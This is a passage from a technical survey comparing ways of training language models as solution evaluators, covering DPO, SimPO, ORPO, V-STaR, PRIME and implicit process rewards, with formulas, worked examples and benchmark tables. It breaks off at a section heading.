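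### SimPO, ORPO and the problem of length

Using probabilities as scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers a solution's total log-probability. A scoring head doesn't have this problem. Suppose one solution has 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −20, and another has 100 tokens and a total of −40. The sum ranks the shorter solution higher, but the average per token ranks the longer one higher, at −0.4 versus −0.5.

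DPO's reward partly avoids the problem because the reference model's log-probability also falls with length. If the reference totals were −21 and −44, the implicit rewards would be β and 4β, and the longer solution would score higher despite its lower total log-probability.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and used the average instead. SimPO's reward is

s(y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y)

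where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss also requires the winner to lead by a fixed amount γ:

loss = −log σ(s(w) − s(l) − γ)

With β = 2, the two solutions above score −1.0 and −0.8. If the longer one is correct and γ is 1, the loss is −log σ(0.2 − 1) = 1.17. SimPO changes the DPO margin in two ways: it replaces d, which differs for each pair, with the same constant for every pair, and it averages the token log-probabilities instead of summing them.

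SimPO mainly addresses a mismatch between DPO's reward and the way a model generates text. Generation roughly favours responses with a high average log-probability, without using a reference model. Average log-probability reversed the ranking of almost half the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly. SimPO uses average log-probability as its reward, so the two rankings always agree. It also cut training time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

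Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removed the reference model in a different way. They had fine-tuned a small model only on preferred responses and found that the probability of the rejected responses rose too. ORPO therefore adds a comparison to ordinary fine-tuning. If p(y) is e raised to the average log-probability, the loss is

loss = −log p(w) − λ · log σ(logit p(w) − logit p(l))

The first term makes the better response more probable, and the second compares the odds of the two responses. In the length example, p is 0.61 for the shorter solution and 0.67 for the longer, so their log-odds differ by 0.28. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the larger experiments.

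Averaging is a drawback for evaluators because it dilutes local errors. If a mistake lowers one token's log-probability by 10, the sum falls by 10 whatever the solution's length, but the average falls by 0.25 in a 40-token solution and by only 0.01 in a 1,000-token one. A short solution with one slightly odd phrase could therefore score below a long solution with a fatal error.

### V-STaR

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known paper to use DPO to train a reasoning evaluator. Earlier self-improvement methods had a model write solutions, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them. V-STaR also keeps the incorrect solutions and uses them to train an evaluator.

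In each of three rounds, the method generated 16 new solutions to each training problem and added the correct ones to the data for the next solution writer. After the last round, Hosseini and colleagues paired every correct solution with every incorrect solution to the same problem, and trained the evaluator on these preference pairs with DPO. Both the evaluator's starting point and the reference model were a Llama 2 or Code Llama model fine-tuned on the original solutions.

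They scored test solutions by their likelihood under the trained evaluator, log π(y), and not by DPO's own reward, which would subtract log π_ref(y).

Measuring best-of-N accuracy usually involves drawing many random sets of N solutions and averaging the results. Hosseini and colleagues found an exact shortcut. Suppose four solutions, from highest to lowest score, are right, wrong, right and wrong, and N is 2. There are six possible pairs. The top solution has the highest score in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so best-of-2 accuracy is (3 + 1)/6, or 67%. In general, if α₀ to α_(M−1) are the correctness labels (1 or 0) of M solutions sorted by score,

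best-of-N accuracy = Σᵢ C(M − i − 1, N − 1) · αᵢ / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They used 128 solutions per problem to estimate best-of-64.

With 7-billion-parameter models, V-STaR beat earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Those gains came partly from better solution generators. To compare evaluators directly, Hosseini and colleagues trained an ORM on the same solutions as a single-round DPO evaluator. On GSM8K, the ORM's results improved little beyond four candidates. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the ORM fell behind the DPO evaluator with more than 16 candidates.

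ORMs may not be this weak in general. Cobbe and colleagues' ORM kept improving on GSM8K until the number of candidates reached about 400. Both evaluators in *V-STaR* used LoRA, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. This may handicap the ORM more than the DPO evaluator, because the ORM's new scoring head must be trained from scratch, whereas the token probabilities DPO uses are meaningful before training starts.

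The comparison also changes two things at once. The ORM used pointwise cross-entropy and a scoring head, while the DPO evaluator used pairs and token probabilities. A scoring head trained on the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective would have shown which change mattered.

### Math-Rev and Code-Rev

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared more training methods and used a wider range of solutions in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification*. For mathematics, several models attempted the GSM8K and MATH training problems, producing 159,778 correct and 100,794 incorrect solutions after duplicates were removed. For programming, the totals were 132,089 correct and 145,345 incorrect. Many programming problems came without tests, so GPT-4o wrote tests for them, and Liang and colleagues kept only those that a reference solution passed.

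They then trained four evaluators from Mistral-7B. One was an ORM with a pointwise loss, and the other three were implicit reward models trained with DPO, ORPO and SimPO. All four used LoRA, the same batch size and the same learning rate. Each preference pair matched a random correct solution with a random incorrect one to the same problem. Each evaluator chose among 64 or 100 solutions from each of six models on GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems. DPO and SimPO beat the ORM, and the two methods without a reference model, ORPO and SimPO, consistently beat DPO.

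Liang and colleagues therefore chose SimPO for their final evaluators, Math-Rev and Code-Rev, and gave Math-Rev a stronger base model specialised in mathematics. These are Math-Rev's results on the 500 MATH problems with 64 solutions each, alongside those from the solution writer's single most probable attempt and from majority voting.

| Model writing the solutions | One attempt | Majority vote | Math-Rev |
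|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.8% | 21.0% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 16.2% | 23.8% | 32.8% |
| Phi3-14B | 23.6% | 46.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.0% | 36.8% | 45.0% |
| InternLM2-Math-7B | 35.8% | 55.8% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 52.0% | 59.2% | 56.8% |

Math-Rev beat voting by 4.8 to 11.6 points for the five smaller models but lost to it by 2.4 points for the largest. An evaluator with about 7 billion parameters can apparently add little to the evidence from how often a much stronger model repeats an answer.

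On solutions from another 7-billion-parameter model, Math-Rev reached 46.6% with 64 candidates, while the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* reached 37.3% with 256. Liang and colleagues credit both SimPO and the more varied training solutions. The base models differed too, so the gap is weak evidence of SimPO's own effect.

Programs were harder to judge. When Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, its most probable attempt passed the MBPP tests 70.1% of the time, but using an evaluator that read only code to choose among the attempts lowered this to 63.3%. Training and testing the evaluator with a written explanation of each program alongside the code raised it to 72.7%. Liang and colleagues suggest that code is too abstract for the evaluator to follow without help.

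They did the reverse for mathematics. A second model translated each written solution into a program, and they discarded solutions whose answers didn't match the program's output. On a balanced sample, this filter kept 90% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. It raised Math-Rev's accuracy from 32.8% to 39.2% for Gemma-7B, but slightly lowered it for Phi3-14B.

### Does the reference model explain DPO's lower scores?

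Liang and colleagues suggest that DPO did worse because its reference model limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. A chat model needs that limit to keep writing well, but an evaluator doesn't have to write, so the limit would have no benefit.

This is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it. ORPO and SimPO both drop the reference model and average over length, so either change could be responsible. Meng and colleagues had already separated the two changes for chat models, using one base and one instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The last two columns give each method's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

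| Training method | Reference model | Log-probabilities | Required margin | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Summed | None | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | No | Averaged | γ | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | No | Averaged | None | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without averaging | No | Summed | γ | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| ORPO | No | Averaged | None | 14.7% | 24.5% |

Dropping the reference model was not enough to improve on DPO, because SimPO without averaging has no reference model and did worse than DPO in both settings. Without averaging or a reference model, training has to inflate the probability of long text whenever the winner is longer, and the resulting chat models wrote long, repetitive responses. SimPO still did slightly better than DPO when γ was 0, which suggests that averaging was the more important change.

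These win rates measure the quality of written responses, so they may not show how well a model works as an evaluator. Meng and colleagues also tested how accurately the rewards ranked held-out pairs, and SimPO was again more accurate than DPO. They found that raising γ kept improving ranking accuracy after the writing had begun to get worse. Developers who need only an evaluator may therefore do better with a larger γ than the 0.5 to 1.5 they recommend for chat models.

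Another possible cause is a mismatch between the training objective and the score. Liang and colleagues ranked solutions by their likelihood, but DPO trains the change in likelihood relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives the incorrect solution a higher probability, DPO can reach a low loss while the trained model still finds that solution more likely. SimPO trains the average log-likelihood per token, so it doesn't have this problem if the same average is used to rank solutions at test time.

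Finally, the reference model may not have restrained training much. Liang and colleagues report that the preference-trained evaluators changed so much that they could no longer write coherent sentences. A more direct test of the explanation would be to try several values of β for DPO and to score the same trained model with and without the reference term.

### Why these evaluators stop being able to write

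In *V-STaR*, the evaluator's own ability to solve GSM8K problems began to fall after a small number of DPO updates, for all three values of β that Hosseini and colleagues tried. But its ability to choose among 64 solutions rose considerably over the first 2,000 updates.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two solutions' scores, so it can fall even when both solutions become less probable. Suppose training lowers a correct solution's log-probability from −20 to −60 and an incorrect one's from −25 to −90. With β = 0.1, the DPO margin rises from 0 to 2.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08. The probability that both solutions lose must go to other text, which appears in no training pair and may be nonsense.

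Liang and colleagues attribute the model's decline in writing solutions to higher learning rates and more training steps than are usual for chat models. ORPO's first term counters this decline by directly raising the probability of correct solutions. The decline doesn't matter for best-of-N, where a separate model writes the candidates. But it makes it harder to use a single network to both solve problems and judge solutions, which is one attraction of implicit reward models.

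### Scoring by probability or by DPO's own reward

DPO's derivation gives β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the score for a solution. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tried this score in *Generative Verifiers* and found that they selected better solutions using the plain log-probability, log π(y). Hosseini and colleagues had noticed something similar.

The result is surprising, because the plain log-probability mixes the learned reward with the reference model's original view:

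log π(y) = s(y)/β + log π_ref(y)

In the two-solution example, the best model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.40 and the incorrect one 0.60. Ranking by probability would pick the incorrect solution, while DPO's reward would pick the correct one. With perfect training, the reward would already contain everything the evaluator could learn about correctness, so adding log π_ref(y) could only make the ranking worse.

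Real training stops well short of that. Zhang and colleagues made their reference model by fine-tuning on correct solutions, so its probabilities may carry some evidence about correctness that DPO training hadn't yet put into the reward. Adding those probabilities back could help. Length may also contribute, since the plain log-probability tends to be higher for short solutions, which leave less room for mistakes.

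Ratios of small probabilities are also unstable. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model is likely to write it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes this problem when comparing two language models' probabilities for single tokens, and multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities so that very rare tokens count for little. Whole solutions contain fewer such tokens, but an incorrect or oddly worded step could still include some.

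Scoring solutions by plain probability also has a weakness, because it favors text that sounds familiar to the evaluator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that a solution's average log-probability reflects both how predictable the text is and how closely its writer resembles the evaluator. After adjusting for predictability, the study found that evaluators accepted more wrong solutions from writers whose text they assigned higher probability. Those evaluators gave verdicts instead of ranking by likelihood, and familiar-sounding text has an even more direct advantage when likelihood is itself the score.

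### How DPO compared with stronger baselines

*Generative Verifiers* also contradicts *V-STaR* on how DPO compares with pointwise training. Zhang and colleagues tested DPO against two pointwise evaluators. The first used the score of one special token. The second, their own method GenRM, asks a language model whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, with no new output layer.

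The tests covered GSM8K, MATH and two tasks with lists of words. GenRM roughly matched or slightly beat the ordinary pointwise evaluator, and clearly beat DPO. A version that writes out a check of the solution before answering did better still. With the largest evaluator, this version raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% for a single attempt to 93.4% for the best of 16.

Arian Hosseini, the first author of *V-STaR*, ran both the DPO and the pointwise baselines for *Generative Verifiers*, so unfamiliarity with DPO is unlikely to explain its poor results there. Both baselines were also tuned broadly. The DPO search covered four learning rates and five values of β, and the pointwise search covered six learning rates and several levels of weight decay and dropout, which both limit overfitting. *V-STaR*'s result therefore probably depended on an ORM weakened by LoRA or by its training settings.

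The reversal also weakens Liang and colleagues' argument that DPO and SimPO beat the ORM because they leave the language model's structure unchanged and so stay closer to its original task. GenRM leaves the structure unchanged too, but its single-token version was at most slightly better than the ordinary pointwise evaluator. Keeping the structure may help a little, but not enough to make up for what DPO lacks.

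### Evidence since 2025

The accuracies from 2024 are out of date. Liang and colleagues' best result on MATH was 76.9%, with a 72-billion-parameter model writing the solutions, and rStar-Math's 7-billion-parameter models passed it within months. The comparisons between training methods are still useful, but they used small models on problems that current models solve easily.

Newer comparisons mostly favour a scoring head. *RMGAP* (2026) tests evaluators on preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and includes two versions of Tulu 3 built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The version with a scoring head beat the DPO version at ranking pairs, at choosing the best of several responses and at ranking consistently. The test is somewhat unfair to DPO, because the DPO version is a chat model whose developers wanted it to write good responses rather than score them. The result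 is still relevant to anyone who hopes to use a DPO-trained model as an evaluator without further training.

Researchers still use implicit rewards but are changing how they train them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) keeps the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference model but replaces the DPO objective with one that trains the model to estimate the value of partial solutions. Its evaluator was better than a DPO-trained one at finding errors in ProcessBench solutions.

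## Can preferences between full solutions yield scores for single steps?

Search trees and Monte Carlo labels require many extra continuations for every step. An implicit reward model might make these continuations unnecessary. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that an evaluator trained only on full solutions can already score each step.

DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), is a sum over the solution's tokens, with one log-ratio for each. Stopping the sum at the end of step t gives a score for the partial solution:

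qₜ = β · log[π(steps 1 to t) / π_ref(steps 1 to t)]

The score for step t alone is qₜ − qₜ₋₁, which is the sum over that step's own tokens.

Here is the incorrect pen solution with β = 1 and invented log-ratios:

| Step | Score of the step | Score of the partial solution |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 × 3 = 18 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| So the pens cost £18 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

Training has made the second step about 12 times less probable and barely changed the probabilities of the other two, so we can identify the second step as the bad one. The last step states a wrong answer, but it follows from the step before it, so its score is close to zero.

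### What the proof covers

Yuan and colleagues prove that the score of a partial solution is a kind of average over all the ways the reference model might finish it. If s(y) is the implicit reward of a full solution y, then

qₜ = β · log E[e^(s(y)/β)]

where E is the average over the reference model's continuations from step t. The exponential gives high-scoring continuations extra weight.

The proof starts from the definition e^(s(y)/β) = π(y) / π_ref(y). This ratio is the ratio for the first t steps multiplied by the ratio for the rest. Averaging the second ratio over the reference model's continuations gives Σ π_ref · (π / π_ref) = Σ π = 1, so the average of the product is the first ratio.

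For example, suppose the reference model can continue in two ways after "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs". With probability 0.1 it writes the two lines in the table, for a total score of −2.0. With probability 0.9 it finishes correctly. The trained model's probabilities must add up to 1, so the correct solution must score 0.50. The formula then gives log(0.1 · e^(−2.0) + 0.9 · e^(0.50)) = 0.40, the same as the first row of the table.

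The ordinary average of the two scores is 0.25 and the higher one is 0.50. Yuan and colleagues prove that qₜ always lies between the average and the maximum. They liken the average to soft Monte Carlo labels, which can underestimate a step when the model writing the continuations is weak, and the maximum to hard labels, which overestimate the step. They therefore expect qₜ to be more accurate than either. But both bounds are calculated from the evaluator's own scores, so qₜ can still be inaccurate if those scores are wrong.

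The identity holds for any two language models, however badly trained, as long as the reference model gives every solution nonzero probability. It guarantees only that the scores of partial solutions are consistent with those of full solutions. Whether either kind of score tracks correctness depends on training.

If the evaluator scored every possible solution correctly, the step scores would be fixed too, because the probabilities of full solutions determine the probability of each token. Real training covers only a few solutions to each problem, and the loss constrains only their totals. Step scores of −0.1, 0.2 and −2.1 also add up to −2.0 and give the same loss, but the large penalty would fall on the last line instead of the multiplication. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes step scores learned this way as "weakly identified".

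### The earlier result for DPO

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, had already reached a similar conclusion for DPO. They assume that each token earns its own reward r, and that the Bradley-Terry model applies to the total reward of each solution. Let V be the value of a partial solution, meaning the future reward that the best model can expect from it, after the penalty for departing from the reference model. With perfect training, each token's score is

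β · log(π / π_ref) = r + V(after the token) − V(before the token)

A token can score well because it earns a reward itself or because it improves the solution's prospects. Preferences between full solutions can't separate the two. When the scores are added up, the V terms cancel except for the value of the original problem, which is the same for both solutions and so drops out of the comparison. Many different sets of token rewards therefore predict the same preferences.

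Rafailov and colleagues' evidence that DPO finds the right tokens is qualitative. In their main example, they took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". A DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters gave low scores to the altered words, and the scores of the other words stayed mostly the same. They call this result encouraging and recommend a larger study.

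Yuan and colleagues' proposition is more general because it holds for any loss, provided the score is a log-ratio. One such loss is pointwise cross-entropy, which treats σ(s(y)) as the probability that the solution is correct and needs no pairs. The step scores therefore come from the log-ratio, not from the Bradley-Terry objective.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out a small drawback of cross-entropy here. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the evaluator can't make every solution to an easy problem more probable. If the reference model solves a problem half the time and β is 0.05, the correct solutions it writes can have an average score of at most 0.05 · log 2 = 0.035, which a sigmoid turns into 51%. The scores therefore can't properly express how easy a problem is. This does not affect DPO, because any constant shared by all solutions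 to a problem cancels.

### Four losses on the same data

To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained copies of that model with four losses. DPO and NCA, a related contrastive method, used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Cross-entropy and KTO, which trains on responses labeled desirable or undesirable, used individual solutions.

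They also reimplemented Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo method on the same data. Each evaluator ranked solutions to 500 MATH problems by each solution's lowest step score. The last column averages the results for 4, 16 and 64 candidates from all three solution writers.

| Evaluator | Mistral-7B, best of 64 | Llama-3.1-8B, best of 64 | Llama-3.1-70B, best of 64 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
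| None (one attempt) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 18.4% | 52.2% | 71.0% | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd method | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% | 50.4% |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0% | 55.2% | 71.6% | 49.4% |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6% | 50.8% | 67.2% | 45.7% |

DPO scored highest, 2.6 points above the Monte Carlo method, while cross-entropy scored 0.6 points above it. Part of DPO's lead over cross-entropy came from the balance of the data. When Yuan and colleagues trained the cross-entropy model on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem, its average rose to 49.0%.

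The second row gives a baseline: ranking solutions by their plain probability under the original model already gets 45.8%. Training with DPO added 4.6 points, and training with KTO added nothing. Cross-entropy on its own also did not beat majority voting. It became the best of the four when Yuan and colleagues combined it with voting by adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer.

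The clearest benefit was reduced computation. For a ten-step solution, Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 extra solutions, whereas an implicit reward model only requires checking the final answer. Collecting the data and training the evaluator took 38.8 times as much computation with the Math-Shepherd method as with cross-entropy.

Scoring requires both the trained model and the reference model, so some of the compute saved earlier is used at test time. Compared with an ordinary PRM, this raised the total compute for best-of-N by about half when Mistral-7B wrote the solutions, but by only 10% when the 70-billion-parameter Llama did. Dropping the reference model from scoring hardly changed the accuracy. Yuan and colleagues justify this by treating the missing reference as one that gives every token the same probability, so that it cancels when steps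 are compared. It cancels exactly only if the steps have equal lengths, because such a reference contributes a fixed amount per token.

Sampling more solutions per problem helped more than adding problems. DPO did poorly with two solutions per problem, partly because many problems yielded no preference pair. Cross-entropy did better than a single attempt for all three solution generators, even with only one training solution per problem.

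Yuan and colleagues then continued training the DPO evaluator on step labels from their Math-Shepherd reimplementation. The extra labels didn't improve average accuracy, which went from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since Monte Carlo labels are noisy and their training method, a step-level version of KTO, may not have been the best one. KTO was the weakest of the four losses in the main comparison.

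Three of the four trained evaluators also became worse at solving problems. Accuracy on MATH fell from 45.2% to 25.8% with DPO, 28.6% with cross-entropy and 35.6% with NCA, but rose to 46.6% with KTO. Cross-entropy uses no pairs, so pairwise training can't be the only cause of the decline seen in V-STaR.

### Updating the evaluator during reinforcement learning

A fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as the language model learns to write solutions unlike those in the evaluator's training data. Updating an ordinary PRM would require labelling new steps throughout training. Updating an implicit reward model requires only the outcome labels that reinforcement learning already collects, and Cui and colleagues built their method, PRIME, around this advantage.

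PRIME starts with three copies of one model: the solution writer, the evaluator and the reference model. In each round, the writer attempts 256 problems four times, and a program checks the results. The method drops problems that are too easy or too hard, then scores every token of the remaining solutions with the evaluator. It updates the evaluator with cross-entropy on the new outcome labels, and the writer with the token scores combined with the outcome reward.

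After 240 rounds of training with PRIME, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on outcome rewards alone. PRIME needed 40% as many rounds to reach the same training reward. Each round took 28% longer, so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time.

PRIME needed to keep updating its evaluator. An evaluator that was first trained on 500,000 extra solutions and then frozen started with high accuracy but got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while evaluators that PRIME kept updating improved. Even with updates, the pretrained evaluator led to worse results than one that started as a copy of the writer, perhaps because the extra solutions came from other models.

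Replacing cross-entropy with DPO's pairwise loss made almost no difference in a shorter experiment, with average accuracies of 32.3% and 32.4%. Cui and colleagues chose cross-entropy because it uses less memory. Pairs are more useful when outcomes are not simply right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies DPO's loss to pairs of AI agents' complete action sequences and notes that PRIME works only with binary outcomes.

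PRIME's success doesn't prove that its step scores are accurate. The step scores add up to the evaluator's score for the whole solution, so PRIME also rewards solutions that score highly overall, which could help even if it credits the wrong steps. Cui and colleagues liken the step scores to reward shaping, which gives a learner extra rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. That guarantee requires the extra rewards to have the same total for every solution to a problem, and PRIME's totals differ between solutions.

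### Can implicit scores locate errors?

Best-of-N evaluation has the same weakness, because an evaluator can select good solutions without locating the errors in bad ones. ProcessBench directly tests whether an evaluator can find the first error, and its F1 score also penalises rejecting correct solutions.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter implicit reward models released by the PRIME team, which scored 31.2 and 31.3. A model of the same size trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels scored 56.5, and Zhang and colleagues' best PRM of that size scored 73.5. But a model they trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels scored only 28.9, so outcome labels did no worse than one kind of automatically generated step label.

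The two models made opposite kinds of errors. On the MATH portion, the second implicit model accepted only 35% of the correct solutions, while the model trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted 97% but located only 19% of the errors. Rafailov and colleagues' mathematics suggests one reason an implicit model might reject sound steps. Averaged over text that the reference model generates, the log-ratio is never positive, and it falls as the trained model diverges from the reference model. A threshold of zero will therefore tend to reject ordinary steps, especially long ones.

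Zhang and colleagues also found that both implicit models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so the models were often behaving like ORMs. We would expect this if training had assigned the low score to the final answer, as in the alternative scores for the pen problem. Two PRMs trained in other ways, including the original Math-Shepherd model, showed the same pattern, so the log-ratio can't be the only cause.

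Step scores don't require a log-ratio either. Zhang and colleagues gave partial solutions to the Qwen2.5-Math reward model, which has a scoring head and was trained only on comparisons between full solutions. It reached 38.9, but it has 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the implicit models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) similarly judges a step by the change in the reward model's score from the end of the previous step to the end of the current one.

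### Training on every partial solution

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* keeps the log-ratio but trains it on both partial and full solutions. Each partial solution gets the outcome label of the full solution it came from. The loss is cross-entropy on the average log-ratio per token so far, with a required margin between right and wrong. A sound first step sometimes gets a label of 0 because the solution failed later. Over many solutions, though, the labels reflect how often similar beginnings lead to the right answer, much like Monte Carlo values with one continuation each.

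The study compared this method with DPO and whole-solution cross-entropy on four base models. The best-of-N figures are averages over two mathematics benchmarks and three values of N.

| Base model | F1, DPO | F1, cross-entropy | F1, partial solutions | Best-of-N, DPO | Best-of-N, cross-entropy | Best-of-N, partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 26.3% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
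| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 7.7% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 19.9% | 20.3% | 20.7% |

Training on partial solutions improved error location by 3.2 to 11.3 points over the better of the other two methods, but improved best-of-N by at most 1.8 points. The choice between DPO and cross-entropy mattered much less. The new method also averages over length and adds a margin, so its gains may not come entirely from the extra labels. DPO reached an F1 of 42.4 with the 8-billion-parameter model, where the gain was smallest, so training on full solutions can teach a model a fair amount about steps.

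The two tests measure different things. When the study gave early partial solutions more weight, F1 for Qwen3-0.6B rose from 39.1 to 40.1, while best-of-N accuracy on MATH fell from 45.2% to 43.1%. Scores for single tokens remained unreliable, since the change in score from adding one token correlated at only 0.02 with whether a continuation from that point succeeded.

The same study's results are less favourable to PRIME. Compared with reinforcement learning on outcome rewards alone, PRIME raised average accuracy by 0.7 and 0.9 points for the two Qwen models and lowered it by 0.3 and 0.6 for the two Llama models. Adding scores from the new evaluator raised accuracy for all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 points.

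Outcome labels still have a basic limitation for locating errors, because a solution that contains an error can get a positive label. This happens when the solution later corrects the error or reaches the right answer by luck. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats a partial solution as wrong from its first error onward, even in these cases. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors. Qwen's PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, got the best overall ProcessBench result in that study.

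### Comparing steps with the same log-ratio

Preferences between individual steps can also train a log-ratio, but the values in Rafailov and colleagues' equation then no longer cancel. Two full solutions both end with no future reward, while two candidate steps lead to different unfinished solutions, and one may have better prospects. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, therefore include the difference in value in the Bradley-Terry objective for a same-prefix pair:

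loss = −log σ(m − γ · [V(better) − V(worse)])

Here m is the standard DPO margin, computed from the tokens of the two steps, V is the value of the partial solution after each step, and γ weights the values. The value term works like the required margin in Llama 2's loss. If m is 0.8, the values are 0.9 and 0.2, and γ is 1, the value term raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.64, so training pushes harder on pairs of steps whose values differ more.

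Yi and colleagues take the values from the scores of an existing PRM and keep only pairs whose PRM scores differ by more than 0.5. They aim to train a model that writes better solutions, so their method passes on what a PRM has already learned about steps and still requires one.

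## Do evaluators based on token probabilities generalise as well as those with a scoring head?

An implicit and an explicit reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they score a solution. The explicit model applies a scoring head to its internal state at the last token, while the implicit model adds up log-ratios over all the tokens. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function. Two evaluators that fit the same training pairs equally well often differ in how well they judge new solutions.

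### The first systematic comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of evaluator on three collections of chat preferences, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested each evaluator on held-out pairs from its own collection and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the evaluator with a scoring head was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in more than 90%. The accuracy of the evaluators based on token probabilities was 3% lower on average on those datasets, and 7% lower at worst.

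A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the style of the responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts and had Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 ranked. The explicit model did better in both tests.

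These differences also affected later training. In iterative DPO, a language model writes new responses, an evaluator ranks them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit evaluator and to 11.1% with the implicit one. None of these experiments involved reasoning, which Lin and colleagues left to future work.

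### How training spreads from one wording to another

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the generalisation gap to wording. They analyse how a training step on one pair of solutions changes the score of a solution outside that pair, holding the model's internal states fixed for simplicity.

With a scoring head, the score is s(y) = u · h(y), where h(y) is the internal state after solution y and u is the head's list of weights. A training step with learning rate η changes the score of y by

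η · σ(−m) · h(y) · [h(w) − h(l)]

The score therefore rises if the internal state for y resembles the winner's more than the loser's. The words in y affect the score only through that state. Since internal states tend to reflect meaning, what the model learns from this pair can also apply to a solution that makes the same argument in different words.

An implicit reward model works differently, as the simplest case shows. Suppose every response is a single token. The model gives each token v its own list of weights, U_v, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(U_v · h), where h is the internal state after the prompt. In the difference between two log-probabilities, the normalising constant cancels:

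log π(w) − log π(l) = (U_w − U_l) · h

Training on this pair changes only the weights for w and l. Two tokens that never appear in training keep their original weights, so their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that the evaluator's accuracy on such tokens stays at exactly 50%, however informative the internal states are. A scoring head trained on the same pairs can rank the new tokens correctly if the internal states separate good responses from bad ones.

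In longer responses, learning can even spread in the wrong direction. The effect of a winner's token b on another solution's token a depends on how similar their internal states are, multiplied by

[1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − π(a in b's place) − π(b in a's place) + Σ_v π(v in a's place) · π(v in b's place)

Suppose the last line of the pen solution could begin with "So" or "Therefore", each with probability 0.5, and that the training winner used "So". The multiplier is 0.5 for another solution that begins the line with "So" and −0.5 for one that begins it with "Therefore". Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one wording more likely makes its synonyms less likely. Training has the opposite effect on the loser's tokens, which can raise the scores of solutions that make the same mistake in different words.

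The argument leaves out changes to the internal states. Real training also makes these changes, and they could help an implicit model generalise, so the experiments trained all the weights.

### Testing new wording and new subjects

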